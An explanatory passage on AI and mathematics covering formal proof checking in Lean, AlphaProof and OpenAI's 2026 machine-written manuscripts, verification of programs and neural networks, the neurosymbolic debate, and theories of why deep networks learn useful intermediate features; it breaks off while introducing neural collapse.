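Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. One such statement is that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A paper proof shows that for any number n there is a larger prime. Let n! be the product of all the numbers from 1 to n, and let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1. Then p is prime. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n!. Since p also divides n! + 1, it would then have to divide 1, which is impossible.

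The statement in Lean is

`theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

or "for any natural number n, there is a p such that n is less than p and p is prime". The proof can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems:

| Step on paper | What Lean needs |
|---|---|
| Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1 | `let p := minFac (n! + 1)` |
| p is prime | `minFac_prime`, and a proof that n! + 1 is not 1 |
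| If p ≤ n, then p divides n! | `dvd_factorial`, and a proof that p is above 0 |
| p divides n! + 1 | `minFac_dvd` |
| No prime divides 1 | `Prime.not_dvd_one` |

Textbook proofs rarely include the step showing that n! + 1 is not 1, but a Lean proof needs it because Mathlib defines the smallest factor of 1 as 1, which is not prime.

Lean turns these steps into a proof term, a single object that contains the whole argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. A very short one appears in Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

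`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

A proof of "P and Q" is an ordered pair of a proof of P and a proof of Q. The term is a function that swaps the two parts of such a pair, and the kernel confirms that the result is a proof of "Q and P".

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, however the proof was found. This assumes that the kernel has no relevant bug and that nobody has added further axioms. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets a user leave a gap in a proof and continue working. A finished proof must not contain it, and a careful reader will also have Lean list every axiom the proof used.

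The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose that someone writes `→` (if … then) in place of `∧` (and):

`∃ p, n < p → Nat.Prime p`

This means only that there is a number p that is prime if it is larger than n. Zero satisfies this because it is never larger than n, so the condition never applies. The kernel would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with primes. Definitions can also mislead. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. And if a theorem's conditions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them by the principle of explosion.

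### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by Hubert and colleagues, connects a network to Lean. The network reads the current state of a proof, suggests steps, and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and mostly explores the promising branches. The network then trains on each success and failure.

Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were presumably unfaithful, but this hardly mattered for training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem as well as a correct one.

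For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, experts translated the problems by hand because a mistranslation would have mattered in a contest. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, another language model guessed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, but took two or three days on each. A companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

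The checker keeps wrong proofs from counting, but correct proofs can still be hard to find. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of a set of university competition problems with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 500 chip-days per problem, or 360,000 times as much computation, it solved 56.1%. On past Olympiad problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### From competitions to 722 manuscripts

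By April 2026 other systems had caught up. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, and two that had formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Meanwhile, general language models had learned to find difficult proofs without a checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, writing in ordinary language with no tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company. With models like this, formal checking can come at the end instead of guiding every step. TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of ten results it published in August 2026, in which the model found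 the arguments, people used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that some of the results without them could contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The wrong sign had invalidated one argument and a construction that two more manuscripts relied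 on.

In late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the collection's main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the collection to prove correct or repairable, but worried about the part without Lean proofs. Nobody yet has an error rate for either part. Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts would be a very low rate, but few people had read the manuscripts closely, and some specialists found them unreadable.

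A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that the Lean code often assumes stronger limits on how fast certain functions change. The Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written one is correct.

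Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. If the theorem at the end of the Lean file is stated correctly, the problem is solved even if the paper has a gap. But mathematicians who learn the method from the paper may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

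### Proofs about programs

Engineers have used the same tools to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested several compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in every compiler. The bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not yet cover.

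Such proofs have taken a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took some 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years. Learned systems could greatly reduce this work, because a network can write both the program and the proof, and checking the proof does not require assuming that either is correct.

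The specification still has to be right. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

### Proofs about networks

Verifying a neural network, rather than checking its individual answers, means proving that a property holds for every input in a given range. The usual property is that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most ε never changes the label. Proving this rules out adversarial examples of that size for that image.

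The simplest method carries ranges through the layers. Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a network computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), lead = 2h − 0.5

where the lead is the score of the chosen label minus the score of its rival. Then h lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the lead between 0.1 and 0.9. It is always positive, so the label cannot change. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

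Ranges can also be too wide. If two units both compute h and the lead is the first minus the second plus 0.1, the true lead is always 0.1. The method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.3 to 0.5, so it cannot prove that the lead is always positive. Exact methods avoid this by checking each combination of on and off units separately, but 100 undecided units can produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

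In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind. They still verified useful properties of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units but only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so they could state requirements in terms of the task. For instance, a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

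Later tools can check some image networks with millions of weights, though mostly for small changes to single images. A statistical method works on larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. With this method, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could classify 71% of ImageNet test images correctly and certify the answers against any change of total size 0.5, where the total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 0.13% of the range from black to white per value. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Language models are much larger still, and it is far from clear which of their properties an engineer should try to prove.

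### Explicit knowledge or more computation

Some researchers think such checking should extend well beyond mathematics. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list 16 requirements for a trustworthy general AI, including the ability to explain its reasoning down to the sources of each premise, revise conclusions when new facts arrive, and recognise what it does not know. They argue that language models fall short on most of these and need explicit knowledge and reasoning, such as Cyc's. This neurosymbolic position favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

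Lenat and Marcus accept that Cyc's knowledge and its grasp of English were often not good enough on their own, and propose that Cyc and learned systems check each other. In one project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis turned up possible links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. A chain might imply, for example, that patients would also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then look up. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often this worked.

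Cyc's conclusions are also weaker than Lean's. Cyc can infer that a parent watching a daughter's first steps is smiling, given the premises that people love their children and smile when they are happy. The logic is sound, but the premises are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, expects general methods that use more computation, above all search and learning, to outperform such efforts. He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, while general methods keep improving. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The record is more mixed than he suggests. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched on an enormous scale, but its designers chose the roughly 8,000 features it used to judge positions. Sutton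 himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a very general form of built-in knowledge.

Sutton's thesis would be weaker if there were a field in which hand-entered knowledge kept its lead as computation grew. If language models met Lenat and Marcus's requirements without any explicit store of knowledge, that would weaken their thesis. Evidence that adding such a store made a general assistant measurably more reliable would strengthen it.

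The results of 2025 and 2026 on finding proofs support Sutton's view. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (December 2024) reported that models working in ordinary language had mostly not got past high-school competition problems. Seven months later, OpenAI's model beat the score that AlphaProof and its partner system had achieved with formal tools. AlphaProof is itself a good example of search and learning, since Lean provides rules and a library but doesn't indicate which step to try.

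The neurosymbolic side has the better case on trusting proofs. The company that found its results without formal tools used Lean to verify some of them, and warned readers about those it had not formalised. Marcus goes further and, as The Decoder notes, counts models' growing use of tools such as code interpreters as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. That definition is generous, since it would include any model that can use a calculator. Neither Lean nor a code interpreter contains the everyday knowledge that Lenat spent four decades entering into Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) uses a different reasoner to address the 16 requirements, partly because Cyc is proprietary and complex. The case for explicit common sense still lacks public results like those in mathematics that support formal checking.

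### Writing the requirements

Mathematics suits formal checkers unusually well because a theorem's statement is often far shorter than its proof. A mathematician can read the statement to see whether it says the right thing, then leave the proof to the kernel. Even in mathematics, translation into formal language is a weak point. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate an English question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, the output gave the date as the one doing the touching. Models now translate much better, but someone still has to compare the translation with the original.

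Most tasks have no complete statement of correct behavior to check a system against. The proofs about image networks guarantee that a label stays the same but not that it is correct, so a network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust by this measure. To prove that a car's vision system detects every pedestrian, engineers would need to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and they trained a network because they had no such definition. Engineers can state and enforce a rule that an agent must never delete files in a certain folder, but they cannot write a complete rule for doing what its user would want.

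The builders of expert systems struggled to write down what experts knew. Specification writers similarly struggle to write down what people want, including in cases nobody has thought of yet. A correct formal proof that XCON completed every order, as its designers required, would not have made its diagrams usable in a factory that lacked some of the parts.

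## Why the middle layers learn useful features

Zeiler and Fergus found that networks trained to label photographs had layers that detected edges, layers that combined textures into dogs' faces, and features that worked on other collections of pictures. The loss scores only the network's labels, so it does not reward a layer for doing any of these things.

High accuracy does not explain the features. Networks can fit random labels, which have no meaningful features behind them, and they can also fit real labels while their hidden layers hardly change. A full explanation would have to answer three questions:

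- Why do ordinary data contain intermediate features worth finding?
- Why does gradient descent find them, when many other settings of the weights would fit the labels equally well?
- Why do they help with tasks on which nobody trained the network?

### Hierarchies in the data

If labels could depend on pictures in any way, nobody could collect enough pictures for a network to learn the relationship. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet's pictures vary in about 50 independent ways. Learning an arbitrary function of 50 quantities would take more than 10²⁰ examples, and ImageNet has about 10⁷. The labels must therefore follow some structure that networks can exploit.

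The usual proposed explanation is that the data is hierarchical. A picture of a person contains a face, a face contains eyes, and an eye consists of edges. A deep network can follow the same hierarchy, with each layer building on the one before.

Mathematicians have shown that deep networks can need far fewer units than shallow ones for tasks built up in steps. One example is repeating a step that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 2x if x is at most ½ and with 2 − 2x otherwise. The graph of this step has two straight pieces. Each repetition doubles the number of pieces, so after 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or about a million. A deep network needs only two max(0, x) units for each step, or 40 in all. A network with one hidden layer needs over a million, because each unit adds at most one straight piece to the graph.

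In 2016, Matus Telgarsky proved a general result of this kind, known as a depth separation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that most depth separations concern what a network can represent, not what it will learn in training, and that Telgarsky's result relies on extreme oscillations.

Cagnetta and colleagues studied training directly with artificial data that they called the Random Hierarchy Model. They generated each example as follows:

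1. Pick a class and replace it with a string of s high-level features, chosen from m strings that all stand for that class.
2. Replace each of those features with a string of s lower-level features, again chosen from m equivalent strings.
3. Continue for L levels. The network receives only the final string, of length sᴸ, and the class.

The researchers chose the replacement rules at random, kept them fixed throughout a task, and let no string have two meanings. Strings that stand for the same feature are synonyms.

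Deep networks learned these tasks from about n·mᴸ examples, where n is the number of classes. Networks with one hidden layer needed a large share of all possible inputs, at least on the two-level tasks the researchers tested. The table shows how quickly the two numbers diverge for s = 2, with eight classes and eight synonyms for everything.

| Levels | Length of input | Examples for a deep network (n·mᴸ) | All possible inputs |
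|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 280 trillion |

Class labels help show which strings are synonyms, although nobody marks the synonyms. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a feature d comes first in two of the three strings for class 1 and one of the three for class 2. Two-thirds of the inputs that begin with d then belong to class 1. Suppose also that d can be written one level down as "gh" or "ig". The choice between these synonyms does not depend on the class, so two-thirds of the inputs beginning with each one belong to class 1. Because both strings predict the class equally well, training pushes the network to respond to them in the same way.

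To check that this happened, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much a layer's activations changed, compared with the change from a completely different input. In trained networks, the swaps hardly changed the activations from the second layer on. Networks needed about as many training examples to become insensitive to the swaps as to reach good test accuracy. The correlations between strings and classes also rose above chance at that number of examples.

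Ren and colleagues later proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from roughly mᴸ examples if training proceeds one layer at a time. Their argument needs three conditions:

- The label correlates with low-level features, so that the first layer has something to learn before the later layers have learned anything.
- A layer can fit this signal without also fitting parts of the task that belong to later layers.
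- Fitting the signal leaves the layer with features that the next layer can use.

The proof assumes the network has the correct grouping of the inputs in advance, and engineers normally train all layers together. It also covers only the success of deep networks, so the claim that shallow ones must fail still rests on experiments and informal arguments. The model does not show that real photographs have such a hierarchy, because its designers built the hierarchy in.

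### Stronger patterns first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) contains some of the clearest mathematics about what gradient descent finds. It analyzes deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no max(0, x) or other nonlinear function between them. These networks compute only weighted sums, so they are too simple to be useful and cannot solve even the exclusive-or problem. But their layers multiply one another, which changes how they learn.

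Suppose a network learns which properties belong to which living things. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with a strength s. A strong pattern might separate animals from plants on hundreds of properties, while a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

For one pattern, let a be the weight from its inputs to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network reproduces the pattern with strength ab, so the loss is ½(s − ab)². In suitable units of time, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

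da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Their product u = ab then changes at the rate

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, hardly anything happens, because the correction to each weight is multiplied by the other weight. But u grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so a strong pattern takes off sooner. The time needed to grow from a small starting value u₀ to half of s is

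t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.000001, this gives 1.9 for a pattern of strength 4 and 6.9 for one of strength 1. A pattern four times as strong is therefore learned about 3.6 times as fast. The logarithm keeps this ratio slightly below four.

A single layer of weights has no such order. Its weight w changes at the rate s − w, so at any given time it has learned the same fraction of every pattern. The table shows how much of each pattern the two kinds of network have learned.

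| Time | Two layers, strength 4 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.005% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 0.04% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 99.9% |

If the middle layer can represent only ten patterns, it learns the ten strongest. It then holds a summary of the data, although the loss measures only the output.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small starting weights arranged so that the patterns do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree. The solution closely matched linear networks that began with small random weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network, though they warned that this probably depended on the task. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, notes that psychologists had long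 used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, as infants do.

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how a single training step changes each layer of a very wide linear network. Every layer's representation gains a component that points towards the correct answers. Its strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers. The loss therefore affects every layer from the first step, and the later layers change most. But the new component improves predictions only if the inputs vary strongly in a direction related to the answer. If they vary equally in all directions, the original representation does at least as well when properly tuned.

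Linear networks show that gradient descent tends to reach some solutions rather than others, and that depth strengthens this tendency. But they compute only weighted sums, so they cannot show how a network builds new features from old ones. They explain the order in which a network learns things during training, but not why its features progress from edges in early layers to faces in later ones.

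### Lazy and rich training

A nonlinear network can also learn without changing its features. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that this happens in extremely wide networks with the usual scaling of weights. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The list ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the slope of the output with respect to every weight at the start of training. These slopes act as fixed features of the input x, and training only sets how much each one counts. The network now works like a support vector machine, which compares two inputs through a kernel. Here the kernel is ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), called the neural tangent kernel.

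A rough calculation shows why width has this effect. Suppose that n hidden units feed the output and that the network divides their total by √n, which keeps the output at a reasonable size when the weights are random. Training then has to change the output by about 1. If it moves every unit in the helpful direction by 1/√n, the combined change is

n × (1/√n) / √n = 1

With a million units, each needs to change by only about 0.001. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden units do not change at all, but the network still fits its labels. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the network instead divides the total by n, the number of units, so each unit has to change by about 1 however many there are.

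*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of a model's output causes lazy training, and that networks of ordinary width can be lazy too. For example, a model might have one weight w and the output α(w² − 1), where w starts at 1 and the correct output is 1. With α = 0.1, w has to rise to 3.3, but with α = 30 it only has to rise to 1.017. The slope of the output with respect to w is 2αw, so it more than triples in the first case and changes by less than 2% in the second.

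In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues repeated one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments with the same two multipliers. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. Some deep networks need a far larger multiplier to train lazily. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), the required multiplier can grow exponentially with depth.

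Lazy training is much easier to analyse, and its mathematics predicts test error well for lazy networks. However, Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks performed worse on images when trained this way, and concluded that laziness was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. Cagnetta and colleagues found that extra layers did not help on the Random Hierarchy Model if training left their features unchanged. Deep lazy networks failed in the same way as shallow ones, even when their layers matched the hierarchy exactly.

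These results tell an engineer when features will change but not which features will form.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, proposed an answer for the early part of training. They considered a network with very small starting weights, smaller still in later layers, and trained one layer at a time. To a first approximation, each layer then picks out whatever has the simplest visible correlation with the label. They turned this into a procedure, Neural LoFi, which learns its features without backpropagation. Let z be the current representation, which for the first layer is the input, and let y be the label, shifted so that its average is zero. For each layer, the procedure has five steps:

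1. Average y·z over the training examples. This gives the single direction in z that best predicts the label.
2. Make a table C whose entry for features i and j is the average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each is a weighted combination of features, and its eigenvalue is the average of y times the square of that combination. Keep the ones with the largest eigenvalues, positive or negative.
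4. Describe each example by its values on the directions kept in steps 1 and 3, and discard everything else.
5. Mix these values with random weights and apply a nonlinear function such as max(0, x). The result is the representation for the next layer.

After the last layer, an ordinary linear classifier predicts the label.

An example shows what depth adds. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label depends on four of them:

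y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The label is 3 if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, and −1 otherwise. The averages are easy to calculate because the square of every input is 1. The last column is for a label that consists of only the final term.

| Average over all inputs | y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | y = x₁x₂x₃x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| y·x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| y·x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| y·x₁x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| y·x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| y·x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 1 |

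No single input predicts the first label, but two pairs do, so C has entries of 1 for those pairs and zeros elsewhere. One of its eigenvectors is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 1. The square of this combination is 1 + x₁x₂, so a nonlinear function can turn it into the new feature p = x₁x₂. The procedure finds q = x₃x₄ in the same way. In terms of these features, the label is

y = p + q + pq

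A term that involved four inputs is now a product of two known features, so the second layer can find it as a pair. Finding it directly in the inputs would require searching 3,921,225 groups of four instead of 4,950 pairs.

With y = x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, every entry of C is zero apart from chance variation, so the first layer keeps random directions and gives the next layer no useful features. This label is just as hierarchical as the other, since it equals pq, and a network that already had p and q would learn it at once. A hierarchy is therefore not enough, because the features learned at each step must also have a simple correlation with the label. Dandi and colleagues call this condition low-degree compositionality.

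Real networks are less limited than this. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent with added noise to train networks with 512 hidden units on labels that were products of a few inputs. With 100 examples, hardly any units were related to the label. With 1,000, a few units had specialised in the relevant inputs and the rest had changed little. They explain this as a self-reinforcing process. Units that happen to start slightly better aligned receive larger corrections, and as they improve, the remaining error shrinks, leaving less for the other units to learn from.

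Networks can do this because a unit such as max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) correlates with the product of its four inputs. Neural LoFi ignores such higher-order signals, which are very weak at the start of training. According to Dandi and colleagues, the squared overlap between random starting weights and a signal involving k of d inputs is typically about 1/dᵏ. With 100 inputs, that is about 1/10,000 for a pair and 1/100,000,000 for a group of four.

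The procedure also predicts how many examples are needed to learn a feature. A finite sample produces chance correlations, and a true correlation becomes usable only when it is stronger than these. In the example with 100 inputs, chance alone produces eigenvalues of up to roughly 0.2 with 30,000 examples, so the true eigenvalues of 1 stand out. With 300 examples, chance produces eigenvalues of 2 or more, which hide the true ones. This would explain why features often seem to appear suddenly as data accumulate.

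Dandi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures by having the procedure separate animals from vehicles. They compared the directions it found in small samples with those it found in 60,000 pictures, and individual directions became stable at roughly the predicted sample sizes. Applied directly to pixels, the procedure found filters for colours and edges like those in ordinary convolutional networks. It was more accurate than networks with fixed random features. It also matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but gradient descent did better with longer training and more data.

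These results are good for such a simple procedure, but they come from a small task with two classes. The theory does not cover attention, which language models depend on. Neural LoFi also never revises an early layer after a later one has learned something, whereas backpropagation trains all the layers together. When Dandi and colleagues trained a real network one layer at a time, its features came to resemble Neural LoFi's in clear stages, but the stages disappeared when they trained all the layers at once.

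If the theory is roughly right, it also helps explain shortcuts. A metal token on a chest X-ray is a simple feature that correlates with the label, and neither this procedure nor a linear network can distinguish it from a sign of disease. Both favour whatever predicts the label most visibly, so they may learn the token first.

### The compression claim

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby offered a more general explanation, which they called the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. They proposed that networks learn good representations by discarding information about the input that they don't need to predict the label. They measured how many bits of information a hidden layer's activations carry about the input, a quantity called mutual information, and how many they carry about the label. In their experiments, both quantities rose at first. Then, during a much longer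 second phase, the layer lost information about the input while the network kept what it needed to predict the label.

*Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the finding was surprising because the loss contains no term that rewards compression. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), the theory also predicted that removing one bit from the representation should improve performance on new cases as much as doubling the training data, because one bit fewer halves the number of different situations the network has to learn about.

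Andrew Saxe and other researchers challenged the claim in 2018. They saw the compression phase only in networks whose units saturate, such as those with S-shaped curves, and not with max(0, x). A small calculation shows how saturation can look like compression. To estimate information, researchers usually sort activations into narrow bins and count how many bins the inputs occupy. Take four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a unit that computes tanh(wx), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1:

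| Weight w | Activations | Bins occupied | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 2 | 1 bit |

The weight has grown, as weights often do in training, and the measured information has halved. A max(0, x) unit has no upper limit, so its activations for inputs 1 and 2 remain different.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) summarises experiments that found no such effect. It also mentions researchers who did observe compression with max(0, x) but found no clear link between compression and accuracy on new cases. Others suggested that the measurements actually reflect examples of the same class clustering together.

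Deep linear networks are a direct counterexample. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites a study in which they performed well on new data without compressing, but it also cites one that found higher accuracy in networks whose final layer compressed more. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) describes work in which fitting and compression happened together rather than in turn, and a study that found consistent compression only in the output layer. Compression is most expected there because the output only has to identify the input's class. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) accepts that compression is an intuitive goal but doubts that it causes good performance.

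The evidence seems strong enough to reject the idea that a universal compression phase causes useful features, but a weaker version may still be right. Networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model discard the difference between synonyms, which is a kind of compression, and Neural LoFi discards most directions at every layer. Simon and colleagues expect an account like this to succeed, but say it must first explain how training carries out the compression.

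### Why features work on other tasks

None of these theories was designed mainly to explain transfer, but the example with p and q suggests that features transfer when the new task depends on the same intermediate quantities. Suppose a network has learned p = x₁x₂ and q = x₃x₄. If a new task has the label p − q, the network needs only two new weights. But if the new label is x₁x₃, the old features don't help, because p and q give no information about x₁x₃.

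This fits the finding by Yosinski and colleagues that early layers transfer better than late ones. Nearly every question about the objects in a photograph depends on edges, but few depend on dogs' faces. In the Random Hierarchy Model, two tasks with the same low-level rules but different high-level ones could use identical early layers, though Cagnetta and colleagues did not test this.

Simon and colleagues point to statistical regularities that many kinds of data share. For example, images and sounds both have structure at many scales, and word frequencies follow a similar law in many languages. The researchers suggest these regularities may be why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. No theory yet predicts how accurate a given network will be when reused for a new task, so engineers still have to test it.

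### "Learning mechanics" and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a general theory is emerging from work like this. They call it "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. It would describe how training changes a network's weights and predict measurable averages, such as test error, rather than track every unit.

They point to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple laws found by experiment, a better understanding of settings such as step size, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. The work on lazy and rich training already has a practical use. Engineers can scale the weights so that features keep changing at any width, which lets them choose the step size on a small network and use nearly the same value on a large one.

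The theory still lacks an agreed definition of feature learning, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers all accept that the hidden activations for a given input must at least change during training, which rules out the infinitely wide lazy network. But a change may be useless or harmful, so this requirement does not identify the learning that needs explaining. The paper's ten open problems include formally defining a feature and finding a solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear, since linear networks lack nonlinearity and lazy ones do not change their features.

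Simon and colleagues also answer several arguments that such a theory will never come or is not worth seeking. One is that capable people have tried for decades without success. They reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are now easy to run, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Their reply is a reason for patience but little evidence that the effort will succeed.

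Critics also say that the networks that theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a complete account of language models is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful before then. They answer those who care only about what a model does by saying that its behaviour needs study at several levels, much as living things are studied through physics, biology and psychology. They also consider the view that AI will explain itself before people can, but think human experts will remain involved and people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can read.

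The most serious objection is that the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say it needs both. Every explanation above assumes that the data have some helpful structure: a hierarchy of synonyms, a few strong patterns, or pairs that correlate with the label. Researchers can build such structure into artificial data, but they have no general way to measure it in photographs or text. Neural LoFi's thresholds are a start because researchers can estimate them from real pictures. The published tests so far cover simple image tasks, and nobody can yet calculate which features or shortcuts a network will learn from a large training set.

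## What trained networks represent inside

Researchers can also study a network's features directly, by examining its activations after training. They have found patterns that recur across very different networks, and can now interpret some features of language models. They have also found that some networks predict very well despite having surprisingly poor internal structure.

### Neural collapse

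In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho kept training image classifiers that already labelled nearly all their training pictures correctly. Three things happened in the last layer before the output:

- The activations for training pictures of the same class became almost identical, so each class shrank towards a single point.
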